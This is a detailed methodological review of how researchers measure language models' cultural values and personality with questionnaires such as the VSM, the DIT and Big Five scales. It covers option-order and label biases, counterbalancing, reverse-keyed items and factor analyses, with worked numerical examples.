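| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.60 |
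| Higher temperature only | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2.61 | 0.95 |
| Higher temperature and tilt | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.82 |

Abels and colleagues tested the method on World Values Survey questions with 12 models and ten countries. They chose T for each question by fitting it to human answers to the other questions, and the spread of the corrected answers was much closer to that of human answers. They also replaced national labels with personas based on real respondents' stated values. These personas usually predicted a country's average answers better than naming the country did, especially for countries such as Ghana that are less well represented in the models' training data. Both steps need survey data, which limits their use where nobody has run a survey.

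The correction would not change a VSM score, because the VSM formulas use only averages. It would help researchers simulate how opinions vary within a country. Raising the temperature alone moves the average in the example by 0.28 steps, or about 10 points on a dimension where the item has a weight of 35. Luther and Brown set the temperature to 2, which may have affected their averages too.

### Comparing models with individual people

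Wightman and colleagues did without constants, dimension scores and personas. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with each of the 50,116 people who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered the questions on values and opinions 20 times in English, and its most frequent answer counted. For one person and one question, the alignment score is

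A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ R

where R is the number of options. The score for a person is the average over all questions that every model answered.

This measure gives higher scores to answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 averages 0.76, while one that always answers 1 averages 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. So the ranking of the models is probably weak evidence of whose values they share. It is safer to compare how close one model is to different groups of people. Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain their main results.

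On average, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09 between the two. They were also closer to people with more education and higher incomes, and to Protestants than to Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians. The gaps by education, income and religion were all smaller than the one between Sweden and Bulgaria. The national differences hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that each country had a similar social make-up.

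Nationality is still a fairly weak guide to any one person's alignment with a model. Country alone explained from 7.3 per cent (Mistral Large) to 27.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual alignment scores. Adding 15 background factors, such as education, income and religion, raised the range to between 27.8 and 42.8 per cent. A rough calculation from the GPT-5.5 figures suggests that a randomly chosen Bulgarian would be closer to the model than a randomly chosen Swede about one time in ten. Individual scores would overlap much more between countries nearer the middle of the list.

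How much country matters also depends on which questions are included. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions on basic personal values, leaving out topics such as climate change, trust and gay rights. For six of the ten models, country then explained much less of the variation, both in absolute terms and relative to the background factors. A model can therefore seem to share a nation's values mainly because it gives similar answers on current political issues.

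## Do the scores survive a change in how the question is put?

If a model's answers express values, they should stay about the same when a researcher reverses the order of the options or asks for words instead of numbers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In their main experiments, they ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 and averaged the results.

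### Opinion questions and cover letters

Khan and colleagues began with 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, such as how important religion is in one's life. Each question had four options. In one version, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and in another the numbers were reversed. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option.

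All five models changed their answers significantly. To judge the size of the changes, Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shift in each model's average with the standard deviation between countries. The standard deviation was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point scale, and the models' shifts were often larger. On a five-point VSM item, a shift of 0.114 is 0.46 of a step, which changes the score by 16 points if the item has a weight of 35.

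A VSM score wouldn't necessarily move that far, because a shift that is equal on all items cancels out. But a preference for certain numbers probably shifts answers less on items where the model strongly favours one answer, so the shift would be unequal across items, and the unequal part would stay in the score.

The hiring task measured preferences indirectly. For each Hofstede dimension, GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters from the technology sector in two opposite tones, for example individualist and collectivist. The five models then said which letter they preferred. Khan and colleagues changed the task in four ways:

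- Models compared the two letters or rated each one separately.
- The scale had four, five or six points.
- Models answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.
- Models gave only a rating or also explained it.

The table gives the size of the effect on the rescaled ratings. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Length of scale | Role | Explanation |
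|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The columns aren't all comparable, because changes with two versions are measured by the difference between the averages, and changes with three by the standard deviation of the averages. Still, asking for an explanation had some of the largest effects. Models were instructed to reason before rating, but the answer template put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have rated before writing any reasons, so the changed instruction alone may have caused the shift.

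Some of these changes also affect the content of the question. A career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably prefer different letters, and people can also reverse their preferences when they judge two things separately instead of together. Another weakness is that GPT-4o may write a poor letter in a "short-term" tone, and a model may then reject it for its quality rather than its values.

### Does one dimension predict another?

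Khan and colleagues used the VSM to test whether alignment with a culture on a few dimensions predicts alignment on the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. They reworded the items in the third person and replaced the original answer options with a single scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

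They then sorted the countries into groups with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller set. They measured how well each smaller set reproduced the full grouping with an index that is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The index rose above 0.8 only when the set included most of the dimensions.

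A model's score on one dimension doesn't predict its scores on the others well, so a match on individualism is not good evidence that the model shares a country's culture in general. Hofstede's human scores gave much the same result, so this isn't a failing specific to models. Dimensions that measure different things shouldn't predict each other well.

### Can a prompt steer a model to a culture?

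For this test, the models answered the 180 opinion questions as people from each of the 15 countries. When the models were simply told to imagine being a person from that country, the average distance between their answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between different countries' answers. The ratio was 1.94 when the prompt had been optimised by software on examples of human answers. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are better stand-ins for a population than a model is.

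The comparison is harder on models than it looks. The human figures appear to be national averages, while a model at temperature 0 usually picks a single option, and one real person's answers would also differ from their country's average. Suppose answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.114 between countries. One person chosen at random would then have a ratio of about 1.9. On that assumption, the optimised prompt did roughly as well as one real respondent from the right country.

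The ratio of 6.14 is harder to explain. By the same calculation, a typical answer would be almost the full width of the scale away from the national average, while random answers would be only about 0.4 away. An error in the calculation or a reversed scale seems more likely than such poor imitation.

### Removing the neutral option

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, after making it choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose the middle every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of nationalities reappeared.

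GPT-4o received each pair in both orders, so a simple preference for the option listed first can't explain the ranking. The model may have a slight leaning that appears only when it has to choose. Or it may have learned to call all lives equal without weighing them equally. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, but it shows that a study using only one of the scales would have missed half the result. Every VSM item has a middle option, so a model can avoid taking sides throughout the survey.

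### Taking away the checkboxes

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) went further and removed the options in two of its four versions of each item. It tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on the 24 VSM items and ten items from the World Values Survey. The models answered as a married, educated 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The four versions were the item with its usual options, the item with the options reversed, an open question that demanded a clear stance, and an open question that invited a free answer. GPT-4o matched the open answers to points on the original scale, and the researchers' own reading agreed with it in about 96 per cent of a sample of 200.

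The next table averages their published results for the five models, prompted in English. The World Values Survey figures are percentages, with partial credit for near misses. The VSM figures are rank correlations between a persona's six dimension scores and the country's published scores.

| Test and country | Usual options | Reversed options | Open, clear stance | Open, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
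| World Values Survey, Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| World Values Survey, Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| World Values Survey, United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |
| VSM, Germany | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| VSM, Bangladesh | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| VSM, United States | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with cultures when they can answer freely, but their evidence is fairly weak. On the World Values Survey items, the free format scores only about three points higher on average than the usual options, and the clearest gains on both tests are for the United States. They also report that an open format gave the highest VSM correlation in two-thirds of cases, but two of the four formats were open, so this would happen half the time by chance.

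The VSM correlations have the same problem as those of Cao and colleagues, since the order of the six dimensions depends on the unknown constants. Kabir and colleagues also compared the order of the three countries on each dimension and marked perfect matches as statistically significant. A random order of three countries matches perfectly one time in six, so no match on a single dimension can be significant.

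The open questions also differed somewhat in content from the usual ones. On the VSM, the usual version had the persona rate the importance of pleasant colleagues, while the open version asked for an opinion on the claim that pleasant colleagues are of utmost importance "for the Germans". Kabir and colleagues also report results in the countries' own languages, but the Bengali figures for the World Values Survey contain a copying error. For all five models, three of the four results repeat the English ones, moved one column to the right.

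Reversing the options gives better evidence of instability. It hardly changed the overall average on the World Values Survey items, but it changed the score for a given model and country by about 8 points on average. GPT-4's score fell from 74 to 49 when it answered as an American, and Mistral Large 2's rose from 57 to 76 when it answered as a Bangladeshi. Some of this could be variation between runs, because the test had only ten items and the temperature was 0.7.

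### Why labels and positions matter

Multiple-choice exams are useful for studying these effects because they have correct answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three exams. Moving every correct answer to option A raised one Llama model's score from 53 to 68 per cent, while moving them all to option D lowered it to 41 per cent.

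A model might prefer an option because it is labeled A or because it comes first in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so the list might start with B, and in another test removed them. They measured how much a model's rate of correct answers varied with which option was correct, as a standard deviation in percentage points. For GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge exam, this was 5.5 normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. Some other models also had a clear preference for certain positions. Neither telling GPT-3.5 to consider the options fairly nor having it reason step by step solved the problem.

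Zheng and colleagues describe the bias as a multiplication:

probability of choosing an option ∝ preference for its label × preference for its content

Suppose a hypothetical model's preferences for the content of the five options on a VSM item are 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which would give an unbiased mean of 2.65. The model also favours higher numbers, with label preferences of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 for the numbers 1 to 5. Its mean is 2.93 with the options as printed, and 2.41 when the options are reversed and the answers converted back. At a weight of 35, the two means differ by 18 points, even though the content preferences are the same.

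Survey questions show similar effects. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, asked nine models 12 versions of 62 World Values Survey questions. All nine favoured the last option to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Larger models changed their answers less, but paraphrasing the question still affected them.

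*The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight versions of a prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56 per cent of World Values Survey questions. Most of the answers stayed within one option of each other, but on a VSM item a difference of one option changes the score by 25 to 40 points.

Much of this evidence comes from old or small models, and some of it from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer labels before it writes anything. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that the written answers of chat models are more robust than these probabilities suggest. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models. Listing an answer first raised its chance of being chosen by 2.1 percentage points, and in 83 per cent of model-question pairs the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws, which covered both orders. But GPT-5 mini had order effects of up to 23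 points on yes-or-no questions, so researchers can't assume that a new model has none.

The order of the questions also matters if the whole questionnaire is in one prompt. In a September 2026 experiment with Gemini, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found that shuffling the questions raised averages on five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30. A shift of 0.30 on one VSM item with a weight of 35 would change the score by about 10 points.

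### What is left after removing the bias?

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large official US survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. The models tended to choose option A. When the researchers averaged each model's answer probabilities over many orders of the options, models without chat training gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question.

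The chat models' answers varied more from question to question but were not much closer to Americans' answers. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

An equal split is arguably the right answer when a model with no persona has to state its sex. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern on opinion surveys that a researcher could easily mistake for a shared outlook. Models seemed most aligned with whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. On the VSM, a model that chose every option equally often would average 3 on each item, and which country it resembled would depend only on the researcher's constants.

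### Counterbalancing and repetition

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or presenting the options in different orders and averaging the answers. In the invented example, the average of the two orders is 2.67, very close to the unbiased 2.65. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used this method after finding that reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which also studied small models, found that the direction of the scale usually made no significant difference on opinion questions, but its length did.

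Repeating a question with the options in one order doesn't correct for the effect of that order. A thousand runs of the invented model with the options as printed would give a very precise estimate of 2.93, which is still the wrong number. Rupprecht and colleagues distinguish consistency, which is giving the same answer to the same prompt, from robustness, which is giving similar answers when the prompt changes. Repetition measures only consistency. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which spending the same money on different orders instead of extra repeats raised GPT-4's agreement score slightly, from 60.9 to 62.5 per cent.

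Fully counterbalancing five options would take 120 prompts, one for each possible order. Zheng and colleagues recommend rotating the list instead, which takes only five prompts and puts every option under every label once. On an ordered scale, rotation produces odd lists, which might, for example, start with "of little importance" and have "of utmost importance" in the middle. Reversing the scale looks more natural, but it leaves the middle option in place, so it doesn't correct for a model's preference for that position.

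Averaging scores across option orders can also make a model that always picks the last option look moderate, so it is worth reporting how often answers change with the order. A model whose answers never change could still have another bias, such as agreeing with every statement.

### Stable ranks, unstable levels

GYROval, the September 2026 benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, gives some contrary evidence. Each of its scenarios offers two defensible courses of action. A model gets two scores, the share of its choices that favour personal freedom over obedience and the share that favour secular over religious values. The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and put the model in four roles. Twenty models took the test in English, and eleven of them took it again in Russian and at a different temperature.

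The scores depended heavily on the model's role. Across all models and both axes, the share was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent, 0.62 when it chose on a person's behalf, 0.67 when it gave advice and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour. The largest difference between themes was 0.21.

To see whether the models kept their order, Didenko and colleagues ranked them separately under each condition and calculated Kendall's W. Leaving aside a correction for ties, the formula is

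W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of conditions and n is the number of models. S measures the spread of the models' rank totals as the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m if they are random. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between pairs of rankings, which is easier to compare across rows.

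| What changed | W, freedom / secular axis | Average W by chance | Average correlation, freedom / secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4 conditions) | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| Theme (7 conditions) | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.41 |
| Language (2 conditions) | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Temperature (2 conditions) | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.99 |

All eight values of W are higher than those that 95 per cent of random rankings would produce. Turning on step-by-step reasoning also made little difference in the five models tested, which kept 90 to 97 per cent of their choices.

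The rankings are most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle, T-lite moved from 19th place to 4th on the freedom axis as the role changed, and gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. An average correlation of 0.35 between roles is low, but different roles use different scenarios, which would change the rankings somewhat even if the role had no effect. Didenko and colleagues estimate the highest correlation they could expect on that axis at about 0.56.

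GYROval doesn't answer the objections of Khan and colleagues or Kabir and colleagues, because it didn't vary the wording or the order of the options. The order is a particular concern because the option that raises the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look freedom-loving and secular in every role and language, and its stable rank would partly reflect that tendency. Didenko and colleagues mention a pilot study that found no substantial order effects, but their records don't include its details.

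If models keep the same ranks under every condition, a researcher can compare them with each other. But stable ranks aren't enough to place the models on a human scale. Suppose three models score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 as agents, and each scores 0.22 higher when judging others. Their order stays the same, but if the average person scored 0.60, two of the models would be below that average as agents and all three would be above it as judges.

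To choose between these results, a researcher would need human answers to the same scenarios in the same roles, but GYROval has no human data. The VSM and the DIT have human norms only for their printed wording and scales.

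## Do consistent answers show a disposition or a habit of answering?

A model might agree with ten statements about worrying and still agree when a researcher rewords them or reorders the options. The agreement could come from something like a disposition to worry, or from a habit of agreeing, which would be just as stable. Adding more statements of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

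Meyer and colleagues separated disposition from habit with reverse-keyed items, on which an anxious respondent and one who agrees out of habit give opposite answers. In their June 2026 study, they conclude that the psychological profiles of language models come mostly from habits of answering.

### A trait, a bias and noise

They describe an answer like this:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's position on the trait. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. The bias b shifts both in the same direction, and e is noise. The table shows three invented respondents and leaves out the noise.

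| Respondent | Trait θ | Bias b | "I worry about things" (forward) | "I keep my cool" (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no habit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average, tends to agree | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, tends to disagree | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Comparing a group's answers to the two kinds of item gives a simple formula for how much of the variation between respondents is bias.

1. Average each respondent's answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and to the reverse-keyed items (R). With enough items the noise nearly disappears, leaving F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b.
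2. Work out how F and R vary together across respondents. The trait has opposite signs in the two averages, so it contributes −Var(θ). The bias has the same sign in both and contributes +Var(b). The covariance is therefore Var(b) − Var(θ).
3. If trait and bias are unrelated, F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b). Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation: ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) ÷ (Var(b) + Var(θ)).
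4. Add 1 to both sides and halve the result. The bias share, Var(b) ÷ (Var(b) + Var(θ)), comes out as (1 + ρ)/2.

A negative correlation means that the trait outweighs bias, and a positive one means the reverse. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, the correlation was −0.82 among people, which gives a bias share of 9 per cent. Among language models it was +0.68, which gives 84 per cent. Any remaining noise pulls both correlations towards zero, so the true difference between people and models is probably a little larger.

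The bias share describes differences between respondents, not the make-up of a single answer. If every model had the same strong disposition, Var(θ) would be zero and the bias share would be 100 per cent, even though the disposition affected every answer. This probably did not happen here, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale.

### What the study found

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 chat models. Ten were proprietary, and the other 46 had 1 to 70 billion parameters and open weights, which anyone can download. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a fresh chat at temperature 0.

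The study used 29 instruments. Five were the scales of a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The rest measured risk-taking, some with questionnaires and some with tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Lottery tasks can be keyed too, by making the risky option A in some questions and B in others. A respondent who likes risk will then switch letters, while one who favors the letter B will keep choosing B.

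On the Big Five, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the models' correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still puts bias at 78 to 87 per cent of the variation.

The study also explains why models can seem consistent. Researchers usually flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before checking whether the items agree. Suppose habit alone drives the answers, and every pair of items correlates at r before flipping. After flipping, two items with the same key still correlate at r, but two with opposite keys correlate at −r. If all the items are forward-keyed, the average correlation is r, which looks like evidence of a trait. If exactly half of the n items are reverse-keyed, the positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, and the average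 is −r/(n − 1).

The models followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, that average was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as very good. On balanced instruments, the average was close to zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Among people, the correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items was only −0.41, and their answers were still consistent on balanced instruments.

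Meyer and colleagues repeated the test under ten prompting conditions, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation hardly changed the results, so negation alone does not explain them.

#### Are better models less biased?

The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones: the average size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open models, across the instruments with both kinds of item. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not significant for any of the five traits.

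How biased the models look next to people depends on whether they are compared with the average or the median person. The average human respondent had a bias of only 0.09. Meyer and colleagues prefer the average because it removes noise from individual people's answers. That is a fair reason, but the average also makes people look less biased than they are, because those who lean towards agreeing cancel out those who lean towards disagreeing. Compared with the median person, the proprietary models were about equally biased on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

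The study included only ten proprietary models, too few for a reliable separate estimate of their bias share. Their forward-reverse correlations were weaker than those of the open models but still outside the human range. The 81 to 90 per cent figure is therefore best read as a result for a panel of mostly small and medium-sized open models.

#### Limits and an untested remedy

The study covers default answers only, so it doesn't show what happens when a model answers as a described person. It covers personality and risk, and it doesn't include models without chat training. Its formula has no term for a habit of choosing extreme or middle answers.

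The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, whereas training a model to please its users should make it agree too much. A tendency to give flattering answers can't explain the bias either, since a respondent who wants to look calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things". The formula counts this pattern as trait rather than bias, so even a small bias share would not prove that a model has the disposition named on the questionnaire.

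Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, an easy remedy that they have not tested. Reversing it on all items did not help, because the habit still pushed every item the same way. With half the scales reversed, a preference for high numbers would raise some scores and lower others.

### What the model implies for the VSM

Meyer and colleagues tested neither the VSM nor the DIT. What follows is a derivation from their formula and the two scoring rubrics.

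Each VSM dimension has two items with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, and it subtracts them in pairs of equal weight. If a model's habit adds b to every answer, the power distance formula becomes

35((m07 + b) − (m02 + b)) + 25((m20 + b) − (m23 + b)) + C

and b drops out. The same happens on the other five dimensions. In this respect the VSM is better protected than most of the instruments in the study, because its keying is exactly balanced.

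But the subtraction also hides a respondent with no opinions, since a model that always answers 3 scores exactly C on every dimension. If the researcher has chosen C to centre the scores on 50, the model's scores will look like those of a moderate culture.

A constant habit of answering can't inflate the VSM's alpha either, because with four balanced items it would push alpha below zero. A negative alpha doesn't prove there is a habit, though. Gerlach and Eriksson found a negative alpha for power distance in country averages of people's answers, where unrelated items are at least as likely to be the cause.

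#### When the cancellation fails

A habit of answering cancels out when one answer is subtracted from another only if it shifts both by the same amount, and it can't do that if one is at the end of the scale and has no room to move. Suppose a model would answer 1 for having a boss it can respect and 2 for being consulted, but its habit lowers answers by one step. The 2 becomes 1, the 1 can't go lower, and a difference worth 35 points disappears. This could easily happen, because the VSM's questions about an ideal job invite answers of 1 and 2.

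The habit also has to follow the numbers. In Geert Hofstede BV's questionnaire, three pairs combine items with different answer scales:

- Item 20 (subordinates' fear of the boss) runs from "never" to "always", while item 23 (having two bosses) runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
- Item 18 (health) runs from "very good" to "very poor", while item 15 (nervousness) runs from "always" to "never".
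- Item 19 (national pride) runs from "very proud" to "not proud at all", while item 22 (persistent effort) runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

A model that prefers certain words will therefore shift the paired items by different amounts or in opposite directions. The next table shows how a habit of shifting answers by one step changes the scores if no answer reaches the end of its scale. Individualism and masculinity don't change in any row, because all their items use the importance scale.

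| Habit | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number one higher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything one step more important (01–14) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step towards agreeing (21–24) | +25 | 0 | +25 | 0 |
| One step towards "always" (15, 16, 17, 20) | +25 | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| One step healthier, calmer, happier and freer (15–18) | 0 | −80 | 0 | +80 |

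A model that agrees too readily and answers "always" too often would score 50 points too high on power distance, more than the published gap between the United States and Mexico. The last row shows a habit of giving flattering answers, which Meyer and colleagues' formula would count as a trait. This habit has the largest effect, and the balanced keying does not protect against it.

A researcher who reverses half the scales on the VSM has to reverse both items of a pair or neither. A habit of choosing numbers one step too high has no effect on the power distance score when no scales are reversed, but it moves the score by 70 points if only item 07 is reversed.

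#### Middling answers and misread items

A habit of answering near the middle of the scale doesn't cancel out. If every answer is half as far from 3 as it otherwise would be, the differences between items are halved, and so is the score's distance from C. A habit of extreme answers increases both. Comparing two personas removes C, but the gap between a Saudi and an American persona would still be halved.

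Good evidence shows that models favour the middle of the scale when they answer as a person described to them. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) extended their audit of simulated Lithuanian employees to 47 text-generating models. The typical model chose the midpoint for 38 per cent of its answers, compared with 21 per cent for humans, and an end of the scale for 3 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for humans.

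Compared with people, the typical model agreed less with forward-keyed items and more with reverse-keyed ones. Its overall agreement was close to the human level, so this differs from the directional bias that Meyer and colleagues found. In their formula, the trait part of the answers is smaller than in people and the bias is hardly larger. The personas could be one reason for the different result, and the models in the audit were also newer and generally larger.

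The audit also covers 14 "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. One of them is JEV, which Asseri and Asseri tested on the VSM. In the audit, JEV agreed with both kinds of item more than people did, by about one human standard deviation on average. If it does the same on the VSM, its power distance and long-term orientation scores will be too high. An error that is equal in two personas will still cancel when the researcher compares them.

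Microsoft-Decision-1 tended to agree with "I usually resist new ideas", averaging 3.86 compared with 1.86 for people, and it answered most negated statements as if they had no negation. Item 24 of the VSM says that rules "should not be broken". If a model answers this item as if the "not" were missing and gives a 4 instead of a 2, its uncertainty avoidance score falls by 50 points.

Researchers can make reversal mistakes too. In the first published version of their audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared models' unreversed answers to 13 reverse-keyed items with people's reversed ones. Correcting this changed the order of the models but not the main conclusion. The minus signs in the VSM's scoring formulas already reverse the reverse-keyed items. Gerlach and Eriksson instead flip those items and add everything up, which is equivalent apart from a constant. A researcher who flips the items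 and keeps the minus signs will reverse them twice.

### What the model implies for the DIT

Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the P-score or the N2 score. The P-score doesn't use the ratings, and the second part of N2 uses the difference between two average ratings. N2 also adjusts for the spread of the respondent's ratings, so a habit of giving middling or extreme ratings cancels out too.

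A preference for certain positions in the list is more dangerous. GPT-3's habit of picking alternate positions was an extreme case, but a partial habit is harder to notice. Suppose a model ranks by content 70 per cent of the time and scores 60 when it does. In the other 30 per cent, it ranks the first four considerations in the order listed. The dilemma has three postconventional considerations.

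| Order of the considerations | P-score |
|---|---|
| Postconventional items in positions 1, 2 and 3 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69 |
| No postconventional item in the first four positions | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42 |
| Average over all orders | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 25 = 49.5 |

Averaging over many item orders removes the effect of any particular order but doesn't recover the score of 60, because the position habit still pulls the average towards the chance level of 25. A model with a strong preference for principles and a moderate position habit can therefore score the same as one with a weaker preference and no habit. The DIT has no reverse-keyed items to tell the two apart, but checking how much each model's ranking changes with the item order can help distinguish them.

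### Do human traits reappear in models' answers?

If models had human personality traits, their answers should fall into the same groups as people's. Factor analysis can test this by finding sets of items whose answers vary together.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* ran two such checks on models from 2023. The first measured agreement with opposite statements by subtracting the average flipped answer to reverse-keyed items from the average answer to forward-keyed items, which gives 2b in the notation used above. This difference averaged close to zero for about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of the people. In the second check, each model completed a Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. None of the models' answers reproduced the five factors found in humans,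 although GPT-4's partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) also failed to recover the Big Five from the answers of OpenAI models given personas.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each of three GPT models, without personas, and compared them with questionnaires from 365 people. In the factor analyses for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait each was meant to measure. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis.

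GPT-3.5 also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but the score does not seem to mean what it does for a person. In GPT-3.5's answers, honesty and humility correlated positively (about 0.4) with cruelty and the other dark traits, while in people's answers these correlations were clearly negative.

This is good evidence against reading the scores as human traits, but weaker evidence that a model has no disposition at all. The 400 questionnaires from each model differed only by chance and in the temperature setting, so they did not come from 400 separate respondents. Jung and colleagues left alpha and factor analysis out of their tests because it is unclear how to assemble a proper sample of individuals from language models.

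#### One large shared component

Comparing many models avoids this difficulty. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, values and anxiety. A single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. Much of what looks like a detailed psychological profile is therefore a single difference between models that many of the questionnaires measure.

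Plisiecki and colleagues think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims inner experiences. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items about things like mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. Human raters also judged 289 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, while socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively. Together, six rated properties explained 22 per cent of the variation in how items related to the component.

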